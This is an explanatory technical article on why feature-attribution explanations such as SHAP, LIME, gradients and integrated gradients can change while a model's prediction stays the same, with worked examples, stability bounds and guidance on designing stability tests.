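# Explanation Stability and Prediction Stability: Why a Model's Explanation Can Change When Its Prediction Does Not

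## What it means for a prediction or an explanation to be stable

Machine-learning models help banks decide on loans and doctors read scans, but many of the most accurate models are too complicated for anyone to follow step by step. People therefore use a second program to list the parts of the input that most influenced the model's answer. This list of reasons can change even when the answer stays the same, as the example of a loan refusal shows.

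*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an applicant named Alice, whom a credit-risk model refuses with high confidence. The explanation program ranks the loan amount, Alice's existing credit lines and the length of the loan as the top three factors. Running the program again on the same model and application puts savings, checking account status and credit history in the top three instead. The model still refuses Alice, but the two lists have no entry in common. Based on the first list, Alice should ask for a smaller loan, but based on the second, Alice should save more. Reruns on four datasets produced many similar cases.

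### Scores, labels and attributions

A classifier computes a score for each class and then chooses one class as the label. Some researchers use "score" to mean a probability between 0 and 1, while others mean the raw number from which the network computes that probability in its last step. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred the raw number when they generated images typical of a class, because a probability can also rise when the scores of the other classes fall. A label carries much less information than a score. If a bank refuses everyone whose score for default exceeds 0.5, applicants at 0.55 and 0.95 get the same label.

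An attribution is a list of numbers, each giving one input feature's contribution to a single prediction. A feature may be an applicant's income, a pixel or a word. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) writes an attribution as a vector (a₁, …, aₙ) and measures the contributions relative to a baseline input with nothing to see, such as an all-black image. Alice's two lists each show the three largest entries of an attribution, ranked by absolute value.

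The explainer E is the procedure that produces the attribution φ. It takes a trained model f, an input x and a random seed s, which fixes any random choices E makes, so φ = E(f, x, s). Most of the confusion about "stable explanations" comes from people changing different inputs to E and using the same word for the result.

### Five explainers

The gradient map, which many papers call a saliency map, is the oldest of the five explainers. Simonyan and colleagues measured how fast the class score changes when one pixel changes very slightly, which is the derivative of the score with respect to that pixel. A single backward pass through the network computes this derivative for every pixel, and the map shows its absolute value. The derivatives are the weights of a linear function that approximates the network near the image.

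A gradient can mislead because it describes the function only in the immediate surroundings of the input. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient map assigns x an attribution of zero, although x accounts for the entire rise. Their method, integrated gradients, averages the gradients along the straight line from a baseline to the input and multiplies each feature's average by the change in that feature. With a baseline of 0, x gets an attribution of 1 in the example. In general, the attributions add up to the difference between the scores at the input and the baseline, a property they call completeness.

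Grad-CAM works on convolutional image networks, whose layers hold stacks of small maps that mark where a pattern occurs. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) weight each map in the last convolutional layer by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, add up the weighted maps and keep only the positive values. This gives a coarse heat map, 14 by 14 cells in two of the networks they discuss. According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the coarseness is useful because pixel-level gradients tend to be noisy and the deeper maps carry more information about the class.

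LIME and SHAP can explain a model's predictions without access to its internals. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME fits a local surrogate, which is a simple model, usually linear, that approximates the complex one near a single input. The surrogate's weights are the explanation. In their example, a model predicts that a patient has the flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The surrogate only has to match the model near this patient's data, so it may be badly wrong for another patient.

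*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. In SHAP, the players are the features, and they divide the difference between the applicant's score and the average prediction, which is what one would predict knowing nothing about the applicant. The usual versions treat a feature as absent by filling in its value from other examples, called the background data. Both LIME and these versions of SHAP rely on random samples, which is how Alice could get two lists.

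### Stable predictions

Prediction stability is how little the label or the score changes when the input changes slightly. The label is stable if every input within some small distance of the original gets the same class. A stricter kind of stability also limits how far the score may move. If the score falls from 0.95 to 0.55, Alice is still refused, but the model's confidence is almost gone, so a change in the explanation would be unsurprising. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026), a study of systems that detect attacks on networked devices, therefore counts a perturbation only if the class stays the same and the confidence stays similar.

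A model's label can change even when its score barely moves. With a cutoff of 0.5, a move from 0.501 to 0.499 flips the decision, so a careful test checks both the score and the label. A small input change that leaves the label the same is called a prediction-preserving perturbation, and stricter tests also require the score to stay nearly the same.

### Three kinds of explanation stability

Explanation stability is how little the attribution φ = E(f, x, s) changes when one varies the trained model f, the input x or the seed s.

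Run-to-run variation, the problem Alice had, is the change in an explanation when only the seed changes. Gradient maps, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM follow fixed formulas, so they don't vary between runs except for rounding errors. For LIME and SHAP, run-to-run variation sets a noise floor, and any smaller change in the attribution could be due to the seed alone. If two runs on the same application already disagree about the top three features, a new top three after a tiny change in income is not evidence that the income change caused it.

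Most papers use stability to mean input sensitivity, which is tested by changing the input, but they define it differently. Among the definitions that *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) collects, one is "how similar the explanations are for similar instances", while another allows only unimportant features to vary. A family of relative measures divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input, in the network's internal representation of it, or in the raw output scores. If the raw scores hardly change, dividing by that change produces extreme values in exactly the cases where the prediction was stable.

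The trained model can also change while its answers stay correct. Hwang and colleagues retrain the model with a new seed, which they treat separately from the explainer's seed. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, instead compared three chest X-ray image networks before and after fine-tuning. They kept only the 2,430 test images (of 3,354) that all three networks classified correctly both times. They measured how much the highlighted regions overlapped by dividing the shared area by the area that either map covers.

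| Network | Overlap with LayerCAM | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ are both related to Grad-CAM, but they rank different networks as the most stable. Elangovan and Ting conclude that a stability score describes a model and an explainer together, not the model alone. That seems right, although the ranking they call "reversed" only swaps the top two networks, and ResNet50V2 is last under both explainers. The networks also got better at the task during fine-tuning, so some of the changes in the maps may correctly reflect what they learned.

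LIME and SHAP can produce different lists of features, but researchers call this disagreement between methods rather than instability, because the explainer itself has changed.

### The four combinations

Suppose an applicant corrects the monthly income on the form by five euros and applies again.

| Prediction | Explanation | What the applicant sees |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | Two refusals, with existing debt at the top of both lists |
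| Stable | Unstable | Two refusals, with debt at the top of one list and length of employment at the top of the other |
| Unstable | Stable | A refusal, then an approval, with nearly the same numbers in both lists |
| Unstable | Unstable | A refusal, then an approval, with different features at the top |

The worrying combination is a stable prediction with an unstable explanation, mainly because it is easy to miss. If a five-euro change in the input reverses a decision, someone will notice and complain. A changed attribution can be noticed only by computing the explanation twice, and a person who gets one list of attributions has no reason to ask for another.

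People also act on these lists. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) imagine a doctor whose software labels a tissue image malignant and highlights one region, where the doctor might then take a biopsy. If the software also labels an identical-looking image malignant but highlights a different region, the correct label doesn't help the doctor decide where to take the biopsy. Someone could even cause this change on purpose, and checking only the labels would miss it.

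An unstable prediction with a stable explanation is easier to understand. Usually the score was close to the cutoff and crossed it by moving only slightly, so a large change in the attribution would not be expected. When both change, the model is the first thing to investigate.

### From unstable labels to unstable explanations

Researchers worried about the stability of labels before that of explanations. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it a wrong label of their choosing. They found one for every sample they tried, and named the altered images adversarial examples. In one set, a network labelled every altered image an ostrich after an average distortion of about 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Random noise did far less damage. Even when it made handwritten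 digits barely readable to people, a network still classified 51% of them correctly, compared with none of the adversarial digits.

Four years later, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) raised the same suspicion about explanations in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*. They trained a network on images of digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, then built a second network for the same images with every value lowered by 1, adjusting the constants in its first layer to cancel the shift exactly. The two networks make the same prediction for every image and have the same gradients, so their gradient maps were identical. Multiplying the gradient by the input gave different maps for the two networks, and so did integrated gradients with a baseline of all zeros. Integrated gradients with a black image as the baseline gave matching maps, because the values for black shift with the data,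 but the maps differed when the researchers added a checkered pattern instead of a constant. Kindermans and colleagues wanted explainers to respond to a transformation of the input only as the model does, and called this requirement input invariance.

Also in 2017, Ghorbani and colleagues gave the definition that later attacks build on. They call an interpretation fragile if someone can produce an image that people cannot tell from the original and that gets the same label but a substantially different interpretation. To find such an image, an attacker maximises the change in the attribution while keeping the label the same and changing no pixel by more than a small amount ε. They found such images for several explainers, including integrated gradients. One such image is enough to make an interpretation fragile by this definition, even if the explainer does well on every other nearby image.

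Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed that similar inputs should get similar explanations. They reasoned that an explanation that is valid at one point should be roughly valid nearby. To measure this, they look for the nearby x′ that maximizes ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, the change in the attribution per unit of change in the input. The result is a local Lipschitz estimate. The formula does not include the prediction, so one has to check separately whether the prediction changed. In one example, a network labelled two almost indistinguishable photographs "bull mastiff", with probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, but the gradient maps looked nothing alike. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had doubts about requiring similar explanations when the model itself is not robust.

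Stability was meant to be only one test of an explanation. An explainer that returned the same list for every applicant would be perfectly stable but worthless. A companion paper by the same pair, *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018), also lists explicitness (whether people can understand the explanation) and faithfulness (whether the attribution reflects what the model used).

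Learning theorists used the word "stable" long before researchers applied it to explanations. They call an algorithm stable if removing or replacing one training example hardly changes the predictions of the model it learns, and they use this property to bound the model's error on new data. A stable algorithm can still produce a model whose explanations jump between neighbouring inputs, because the definition compares two models' predictions on the same input, not one model's attributions on different inputs.

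## Why an explanation can change when the prediction does not

A model's prediction depends only on its score at a given input, while a gradient explanation depends on how quickly that score changes as each input feature changes. Two similar inputs can have the same score but different gradients, so the explanation can change while the prediction stays the same.

Explanations often change when the predicted label does not. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) compares explanations from before and after researchers altered a text, across 64,800 cases. For BERT, a widely used text model, the explanations flipped at a rate of 0.475 over all cases and 0.471 over cases where the label stayed the same. Label changes can therefore account for very little of the instability, although the prediction scores may still have changed.

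### Same height, different slope

Suppose a bank's risk score is the larger of an applicant's two debts, f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂), where x₁ is credit-card debt and x₂ is a car loan, both in units of 10,000 euros. An applicant with debts of (1.00, 0.99) has a score of 1.00. If the applicant moves 100 euros of debt from the card to the car loan, the debts become (0.99, 1.00) and the score is still 1.00.

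| | Debts (1.00, 0.99) | Debts (0.99, 1.00) |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | (1.00, 0) | (0, 1.00) |
| Shapley values, baseline 0 | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) |

Both gradients are correct. Before the transfer, a slightly larger card debt would raise the score and a slightly larger car loan would not; after the transfer, the reverse is true. Ghorbani and colleagues likewise explain that, for the images they attacked, each gradient map correctly measures the network's sensitivity at its own input, and that the maps differ because the network responds differently at the two inputs.

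Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path, doesn't help here. The straight line from (0, 0) to (1.00, 0.99) stays in the region where the card debt is larger, so the card gets the whole score. After the transfer, the entire line lies in the other region. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, lists integrated gradients as continuous in the input. That is true for a model with a continuous gradient, but not for this one.

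The transfer changes each debt's Shapley value by only 0.01. A debt's Shapley value is the average of how much it raises the score when added first and when added second. Before the transfer, adding the card debt first raises the score from 0 to 1.00, and adding it second raises the score from 0.99 to 1.00, so its Shapley value is the average of 1.00 and 0.01, or 0.505. Although the values barely change, their order reverses, so an applicant who sees only a ranked list of reasons will find the car loan at the top instead of the card.

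A prediction can also change when the explanation does not. Suppose the bank scores applicants with f = 2x₁ + x₂ and refuses anyone who scores at least 3. An applicant at (1.00, 0.99) scores 2.99 and gets the loan, while an applicant at (1.00, 1.01) scores 3.01 and is refused. The gradient is (2, 1) for both applicants because a linear model has the same gradient everywhere.

### How fast the slope changes

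For a smooth model, the Hessian H describes how the slope changes. It is a table of second derivatives, in which the entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope for feature i changes as feature j moves. When the input moves from x to x + δ, the gradient changes at the rate H(x + tδ)δ as t goes from 0 to 1. Adding up these changes gives

∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x) = ∫₀¹ H(x + tδ) δ dt ≈ Hδ,

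where the approximation holds if the Hessian stays nearly constant over the step. The score changes by

f(x + δ) − f(x) ≈ ∇f(x)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

The first term of the second formula is zero if δ is at right angles to the gradient. The remaining term shrinks with the square of the step size, while Hδ, the approximate change in the gradient, shrinks only in proportion to the step size. A small step can therefore change the gradient much more than the score.

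For example, let f = x₁ + 50x₂². At (1, 0) the score is 1 and the gradient is (1, 0), so x₂ appears to have no importance. The only nonzero entry of the Hessian is the second derivative with respect to x₂, which is 100. Moving x₂ from 0 to 0.01 therefore changes the slope with respect to x₂ by 100 × 0.01 = 1, and the gradient becomes (1, 1). The two features now look equally important, but the score has risen only from 1 to 1.005.

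Many networks use ReLU, so they aren't smooth. As Sarpong and Commey note, the score of a ReLU network is piecewise linear in the input and its gradient is piecewise constant. The Hessian is zero inside each piece, so Hδ correctly predicts no change in the gradient until the input crosses into another piece, where the gradient jumps. The max function is the simplest case, with two pieces that meet where the debts are equal. Researchers usually replace ReLU with softplus to study such networks with second derivatives. Softplus is the smooth curve (1/β) log(1 + e^(βx)), which gets closer to ReLU as β grows.

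### From one neuron to two layers

Ghorbani and colleagues looked for the simplest model whose gradient map an attacker can change. A linear model won't do, since its gradient is the weight vector w at every input. They therefore passed the weighted sum through one curved function g, such as the logistic function, which turns a sum into a probability. The model is then S = g(w·x), its gradient is g′(w·x)w, and a small step δ changes the gradient by about g″(w·x)(w·δ)w. As a share of its original value, each feature's attribution changes by

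(w·δ) g″(w·x) / g′(w·x).

If the attacker may change each feature by at most ε, the most effective step moves every feature by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, which makes w·δ equal to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Ghorbani and colleagues assume that the sum of the squared weights stays fixed as the number of features grows, because training usually penalises large weights. The sum of the absolute weights can still grow. If the squared weights sum to 1 and all weights are equal in size, the absolute weights sum to 10 for 100 features and to 388 for the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 pixel colour image.

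For example, if ε = 0.001 and g is a logistic function with a score of 0.9, then g″/g′ is −0.8. By the formula, each attribution falls by 0.8% with 100 features and by 31% with the image, although no input value changes by more than 0.001.

But this model can't account for the changed explanations that people worry about. All the attributions shrink by the same percentage, so their order and ratios stay the same. Ghorbani and colleagues divide every map by its total before comparing two maps, so their measure would show no change. The same step is also the most effective way to change the prediction, and in the image example it moves the score from 0.90 to 0.93. Any step that doesn't change the score doesn't change the gradient either.

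A second layer removes both limits. Now S = v₁g(w₁·x) + v₂g(w₂·x) + …, and the gradient is the sum of the hidden neurons' weight vectors, each multiplied by that neuron's v and its slope g′. A step can raise one neuron's slope and lower another's, and so change the gradient's direction, not just its size. For example, let S = g(x₁) + g(x₂) with a logistic g, so that S has no kinks. At (1.1, 0.9) the score is 1.461 and the gradient is (0.187, 0.206). At (0.9, 1.1) the score is the same, but the gradient is (0.206, 0.187), so x₁ now ranks above x₂.

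In an appendix, Ghorbani and colleagues compare the direction in which a two-layer network's gradient changes fastest with the direction in which its score changes fastest. They assume that the hidden neurons' weight vectors are at right angles to each other, in which case the gradient changes fastest along one of these vectors and the score changes fastest along a mixture of them. They conclude that the two directions differ unless g′ = g″. That exception seems unnecessary, because one of the vectors can't be parallel to a mixture of several.

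The direction that changes the explanation fastest need not be at right angles to the direction that changes the score fastest. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore also measured the angle between them on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, using a network with softplus in place of ReLU. The axis of their histogram runs from about 30 to 150 degrees, and they describe the directions as "generally orthogonal" without giving an average. A small step in the direction that changes the explanation fastest hardly affects the score if the angle is 90 degrees, but at 60 or 120 degrees it changes the score half as fast as the steepest possible step would.

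Right angles would be unremarkable, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and two random directions in that many dimensions are almost always within about three degrees of perpendicular. If the measured angles really fill the range of the axis, the two directions are related for some images. That makes an attack a little harder but doesn't prevent it, since the attacker can remove the part of the step that points along the gradient and keep the rest.

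### Curved surfaces of equal score

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) explained the same effect geometrically in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*. All inputs with the same score form a surface, like a contour line on a map, and the gradient at each point is at right angles to it. An attacker who wants to keep the score constant has to move the input along this surface, and the gradient can change direction only if the surface bends.

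Curvature measures how quickly it turns. On a circle with a radius of 1, a walk of length 0.01 turns the perpendicular direction by about 0.6 degrees. On a circle with a radius of 0.01, the same walk turns it by 57 degrees. A surface in many dimensions can bend at a different rate in each direction, and mathematicians call the basic rates its principal curvatures. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that

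‖n(p) − n(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ| · d(p, p₀),

where n is the gradient scaled to length 1, λ is the principal curvature with the largest absolute value in the neighbourhood, and d(p, p₀) is the length of the shortest path between the two inputs along the surface. The proof adds up the turning along the path, which is never faster than |λ|. It requires a softplus network whose gradient stays above some minimum length near the input.

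The proof also shows that, apart from its sign, the curvature equals the Hessian, restricted to directions within the surface, divided by the length of the gradient. A surface can therefore bend sharply because the second derivatives are large or because the gradient is short. The model with one neuron was immune because its surfaces of equal score are flat, so the direction of its gradient does not change.

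For the bank's max function, the surface of score 1.00 is two straight edges that meet at a corner at (1, 1). The path along it from (1.00, 0.99) to (0.99, 1.00) is only 0.02 long, but the gradient makes a quarter turn at the corner, where the curvature is infinite. ReLU networks can have many such corners. The theorem's upper bound on the curvature grows in proportion to β, so it becomes infinite as softplus approaches ReLU. For an actual ReLU network, the theorem therefore explains what goes wrong but gives no usable guarantee. High curvature also does not always cause a large change in the gradient, because a step in a direction where the surface is flat does not change the gradient.

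Dombrowski and colleagues also showed that an attacker can exploit this freedom. For each of six explainers, they took 100 random images and searched for small changes that would make an image's explanation match that of a different image. In one case, they gave a picture of a dog the explanation map of a picture of a cat. All the labels stayed the same, and the median change in the network's outputs was around 0.001. The attack also worked on explainers that pass relevance backwards through the network by fixed rules instead of using the plain gradient. The theorem doesn't cover those explainers, although Dombrowski and colleagues expect that a similar one would.

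Curvature doesn't determine the stability of every type of explanation. Some explanations of transformers, the networks behind most language models, use the attention weights, which are positive numbers that sum to 1 and set how much the network draws on each part of the input. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) proves that the largest possible change in these weights depends on how unevenly the network can distribute them. If the weights always have to stay nearly equal, no perturbation can change them much. Training with a larger learning rate lowered the curvature and made gradient maps more stable, but it often didn't make attention weights more stable.

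### Explainers that remove features

SHAP compares predictions with and without a feature, so it relies on the model's outputs at several inputs rather than on slopes. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, studied a family of such explainers, including SHAP, LIME and leave-one-out, which removes one feature at a time. With d features there are 2^d coalitions, or subsets of features to keep. For each coalition, the explainer replaces the absent features to produce a masked input. Every explainer in the family computes a weighted sum of the predictions for these masked inputs, using fixed weights.

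For SHAP, a limit on the change follows in a few steps. The Shapley value of a feature is a weighted average of differences, each of the form "prediction with the feature minus prediction without it", and the weights add up to 1. Suppose that a perturbation changes none of the masked predictions by more than η. Each difference then changes by at most 2η, and so does their average. Over all d features, the length of the change in the attribution is at most 2√d·η. If the score never changes by more than L per unit of distance, where L is the model's Lipschitz constant, then η is at most L‖x − x′‖, and

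‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ 2√d · L · ‖x − x′‖.

The max function has L = 1, so the limit for the 100-euro transfer is 0.04. The actual change in the Shapley values has length 0.014.

The same argument shows when a ranking cannot change. If each attribution can move by at most 2η, two features can swap places only if their attributions were no more than 4η apart. In the bank example, η is 0.01, so 4η is 0.04. The attributions of the two debts differ by 0.01, so the swap was possible. If an applicant's top two reasons had attributions of 0.60 and 0.40, those reasons could not have swapped.

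This limit applies if the explainer replaces absent features with fixed baseline values, or with background data drawn independently of the features it keeps. Some versions of SHAP instead draw replacements that fit the features they keep, such as a plausible loan amount for someone with this income. A small change in income then also changes the replacements. For these versions, Lin and colleagues replace L with L + 2BM, where B is the largest possible absolute score and M is an upper limit on how quickly the distribution of the absent features can change. M is zero if the features are independent. For two normally distributed features with variance 1 and correlation 0.99, their formula gives an M of about 5. If L and B are both 1, the factor rises from 1 to about 11.

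These results rest on strong assumptions. L must hold for every pair of inputs, including inputs that no real applicant would ever have, and the scores must be bounded. The main result also assumes exact masked predictions, so it leaves out the run-to-run variation from random sampling. Lin and colleagues call the limits conservative. For an image with 150,528 values, 2√d is 776, which is too large to rule out much. Their experiments on wine quality and handwritten digits still support the general idea, because the Shapley values changed less for networks trained with a stronger penalty on large weights, which tends to lower L.

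A gradient explanation needs a stronger guarantee than a limit on the model's slope, because the slope can stay within that limit and still change quickly. For example, in f = x₁ + 0.01 sin(100x₂), the sine term adds a fine ripple to a simple model. The score never differs from x₁ by more than 0.01, but the gradient with respect to x₂ falls from 1 to about −1 as x₂ increases from 0 to 0.031. With a baseline of 0, the Shapley value of x₂ is 0.01 sin(100x₂), which never exceeds 0.01 in size. The ripple therefore has little effect on the SHAP values, while the gradient map depends on which side of a ripple the input is on.

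Integrated gradients depends on both the slope and how fast the slope changes. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) proposes a variant of the method and bounds one part of the change in the variant's attributions by (L + ½L′D)‖δ‖, where L′ is the Lipschitz constant of the gradient and D is the distance from the baseline to the input. The same bound holds for the whole change in ordinary integrated gradients. The factor of ½ appears because a change to the input moves that end of the path by the full amount but leaves the baseline fixed. L′ is infinite for the max function, which is why integrated gradients flipped completely in the bank example.

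### Why stability at the original input is not enough

These results don't justify trusting the Shapley values just because the prediction is stable around an applicant's data. The limit on the Shapley values depends on all 2^d masked predictions, where d is the number of features, and the prediction for the original input is only one of them. With 20 features, there are more than a million masked predictions.

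Even a model with two features can have an explanation that changes when its prediction does not. Suppose the model gives every realistic applicant a score of 1, and SHAP uses a baseline of 0. When SHAP removes x₂, the score is 1 if x₁ is at least 1, and 0 otherwise. The table compares two nearby applicants.

| Features kept | Score for (1.00, 1.00) | Score for (0.99, 1.00) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
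| Only x₁ | 1 | 0 |
| Only x₂ | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The Shapley values are (1, 0) for the first applicant and (0.5, 0.5) for the second, and the whole difference comes from one masked input. The prediction is 1 for both applicants and for everyone like them, so no test on realistic inputs would reveal a problem.

Masked inputs like this are a concern because removing features often creates combinations that were absent from the model's training data. Lin and colleagues show that two models can agree on all realistic inputs and still have different attributions if the explainer replaces the removed features without regard to the remaining ones. Drawing replacements that fit the remaining features avoids this problem but adds the term 2BM, so explanations become less sensitive to changes in the model and potentially more sensitive to changes in the input.

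Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) note in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* that SHAP values can be stable only if the model is, because they add up to the prediction. If the average prediction stays fixed and none of the d attributions moves by more than s, the score can't move by more than d·s. But SHAP values can change even when the score is stable. For gradients, neither kind of stability implies the other. Günther and colleagues propose that explanation providers should state how stable an explanation is, since users can't tell from the explanation itself.

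A single Lipschitz constant that holds everywhere is hard to compute for a neural network, and one steep spot can make it enormous. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, therefore let the condition fail for some pairs of inputs. They draw two inputs at random from the data, keep the pair if the inputs are within a distance r of each other, and require that

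|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

holds with a probability of at least 1 − α. They then define the astuteness of an explainer as the probability that two such inputs have attributions no further apart than λ‖x − x′‖. For SHAP with ordinary Euclidean distance, they prove that the astuteness is at least 1 − β for λ = 2√d·L, where β is at least as large as α. The factor 2√d·L is the same as in the result of Lin and colleagues, but now the guarantee covers most pairs instead of all of them.

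Masked inputs account for the difference between α and β. Khan and colleagues set removed features to zero and assume that the data distribution also covers these masked inputs. They state that β is close to α if masked inputs are very rare in the data. This is hard to accept, because α then measures almost nothing about the model's behavior on masked inputs. In the example with two applicants, α can be practically zero while the Shapley values still change sharply. It is safer to assume that one has to test the model on the masked inputs themselves.

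Khan and colleagues trained a four-layer network with a strong, a weak or no limit on its Lipschitz constant. With a stronger limit, astuteness reached 1 at a smaller λ, as expected from the theorem. They also compared the measured astuteness with the predicted minimum for SHAP and two other explainers, using four kinds of model on seven datasets. The measured value was always higher, by between 0.003 and 0.761 when summarised over a range of λ, so the predicted minimum held but was often far too low. They set r to the median distance between training examples, so about half of all pairs counted as close. The results therefore apply more to typical pairs of people than to pairs that differ only by a five-euro correction.

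The theorems also don't cover LIME, one of the most common explainers. For tabular data, LIME can sort each feature into bins before fitting its surrogate, for example incomes from 2,000 to 3,000 euros. Khan and colleagues point out that two applicants whose features all fall into the same bins then get the same explanation if LIME uses enough samples, while two almost identical applicants on either side of a bin's edge can get completely different ones. Making the model smoother doesn't prevent this, because the bins cause the jump.

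## Designing a test that separates the two

A test of explanation stability looks for changes that neither a changed prediction nor the explainer's own randomness can account for. It has seven steps:

1. Fix the model, the input and every setting of the explainer.
2. Run the explainer several times on the unchanged input. The differences between these runs are the noise floor.
3. Choose small changes to the input.
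4. Record the label and the score for each changed input.
5. Keep the pairs of inputs that get the same prediction, and count the pairs that don't.
6. Measure the distance between the two explanations in each remaining pair.
7. Compare these distances with the noise floor and with what chance would produce.

### Changing one thing at a time

Sarpong and Commey argue that an attribution is meaningful only relative to choices such as the baseline and the background data, and that researchers should therefore report these choices. A stability test must also use the same choices for both explanations.

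In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Patel then rounded everyone's age to the middle of an age bracket and measured how the LIME and SHAP explanations changed. A fingerprint of every tree, taken before and after, confirmed that the model had stayed the same. Patel also switched off LIME's default binning, which would have grouped the ages even when they had not been rounded.

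The test still changed more than one person's age. Patel proved that, for the version of SHAP in the study, rounding the ages before they enter the model is equivalent to rounding them in both the explained input and the background data. Isolating the effect of the input requires keeping the background data unchanged.

### Choosing the changes

A test can measure how an explanation typically responds to random changes in the input, or it can search for the worst change. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched with an optimiser that could evaluate 200 nearby inputs, or 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, draw nearby inputs at random and keep the largest change in the explanation. This can underestimate the worst case, because the sample may miss it, but cannot overestimate it. Sengupta, Maharjan and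 colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, average over random changes, which describes ordinary use better but can hide a rare failure.

A worst-case search can mislead if the explainer is random. A search that tries 40 inputs and keeps the largest change will tend to pick a run with unusual random samples. A fair comparison is the largest change among 40 reruns on the unchanged input.

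The changed inputs should also be realistic, because a model can behave strangely on inputs unlike its training data. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* scales the noise for each feature to 1% of the range that covers the middle half of its values, leaves yes/no features and counts unchanged, and keeps every value between the 0.5th and 99.5th percentiles of the validation data. Even so, adding noise separately to the smallest, average and largest packet sizes can push the average above the largest, which is impossible in real traffic.

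For categorical data, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest comparing each test example only with other test examples within a set distance. All the inputs are then real, but an unusual applicant may have no neighbours within that distance.

### Keeping the pairs with the same prediction

*Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) keeps a pair of images if the model's top class is the same for both. This rule works for any classifier and needs no score cutoff, but it also keeps pairs in which the model's confidence drops sharply. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* addresses this by also requiring the model's probabilities for the two images to be within 0.05 of each other.

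A limit on the change in probability can still allow a large change in the score the explainer uses. For XGBoost, a model built from many decision trees, SHAP by default explains the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). A fall in probability from 0.999 to 0.950 passes the 0.05 limit, but the log-odds drop from 6.9 to 2.9. SHAP values add up to the difference between the score and the average prediction, so their sum must also fall by 4.0. The filter should therefore measure changes in the same score that the explainer uses.

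Filtering also leaves mostly pairs from inputs on which the model is confident, because inputs near the decision boundary are the most likely to be removed. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar therefore report the share of pairs that remain, which ranged from 0% to 94.4% depending on the network, the dataset and the type of change. A stability score based on a few percent of the pairs is weak evidence about the rest.

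The pairs that pass the filter are not all independent. If five changed versions of one record pass, they count as one test of that record, not five. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* first averages the results for each original record, then computes the uncertainty by resampling the records.

### Measuring the distance between two explanations

Suppose an explainer gives these three attributions for four features:

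- A = (0.30, 0.29, 0.28, 0.05)
- B = (0.28, 0.29, 0.30, 0.05)
- C = (0.60, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05)

B has almost the same numbers as A but a different top feature. C has very different numbers from A, but its features are in the same order. The measure determines whether B or C counts as the larger change from A.

**Euclidean distance** is the square root of the summed squared differences. It is 0.028 between A and B, and 0.36 between A and C.

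**Spearman correlation** compares only the order. For d features with ranks Rᵢ and Rᵢ′ in the two explanations, and no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ(Rᵢ − Rᵢ′)² / (d(d² − 1)).

The first and third features swap ranks between A and B, so the squared rank differences sum to 2² + 2² = 8 and ρ = 1 − 48/60 = 0.2. Between A and C, ρ is 1. Researchers often rank features by absolute value, as in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Income then keeps its rank even if it changes from the strongest reason for a loan to the strongest reason against it, so the signs need a separate check.

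**Top-k Jaccard overlap** is the number of features in both top-k lists divided by the number in at least one of them. For A and B, it is 0 for k = 1, 1/3 for k = 2 and 1 for k = 3, so a researcher who reports only the top three would find no change.

**Rank-biased overlap** avoids choosing a single k. It takes the share of features that the two lists have in common at each depth m and gives less weight to greater depths:

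RBO = (1 − p) Σ pᵐ⁻¹ · (number of shared features in the top m) / m.

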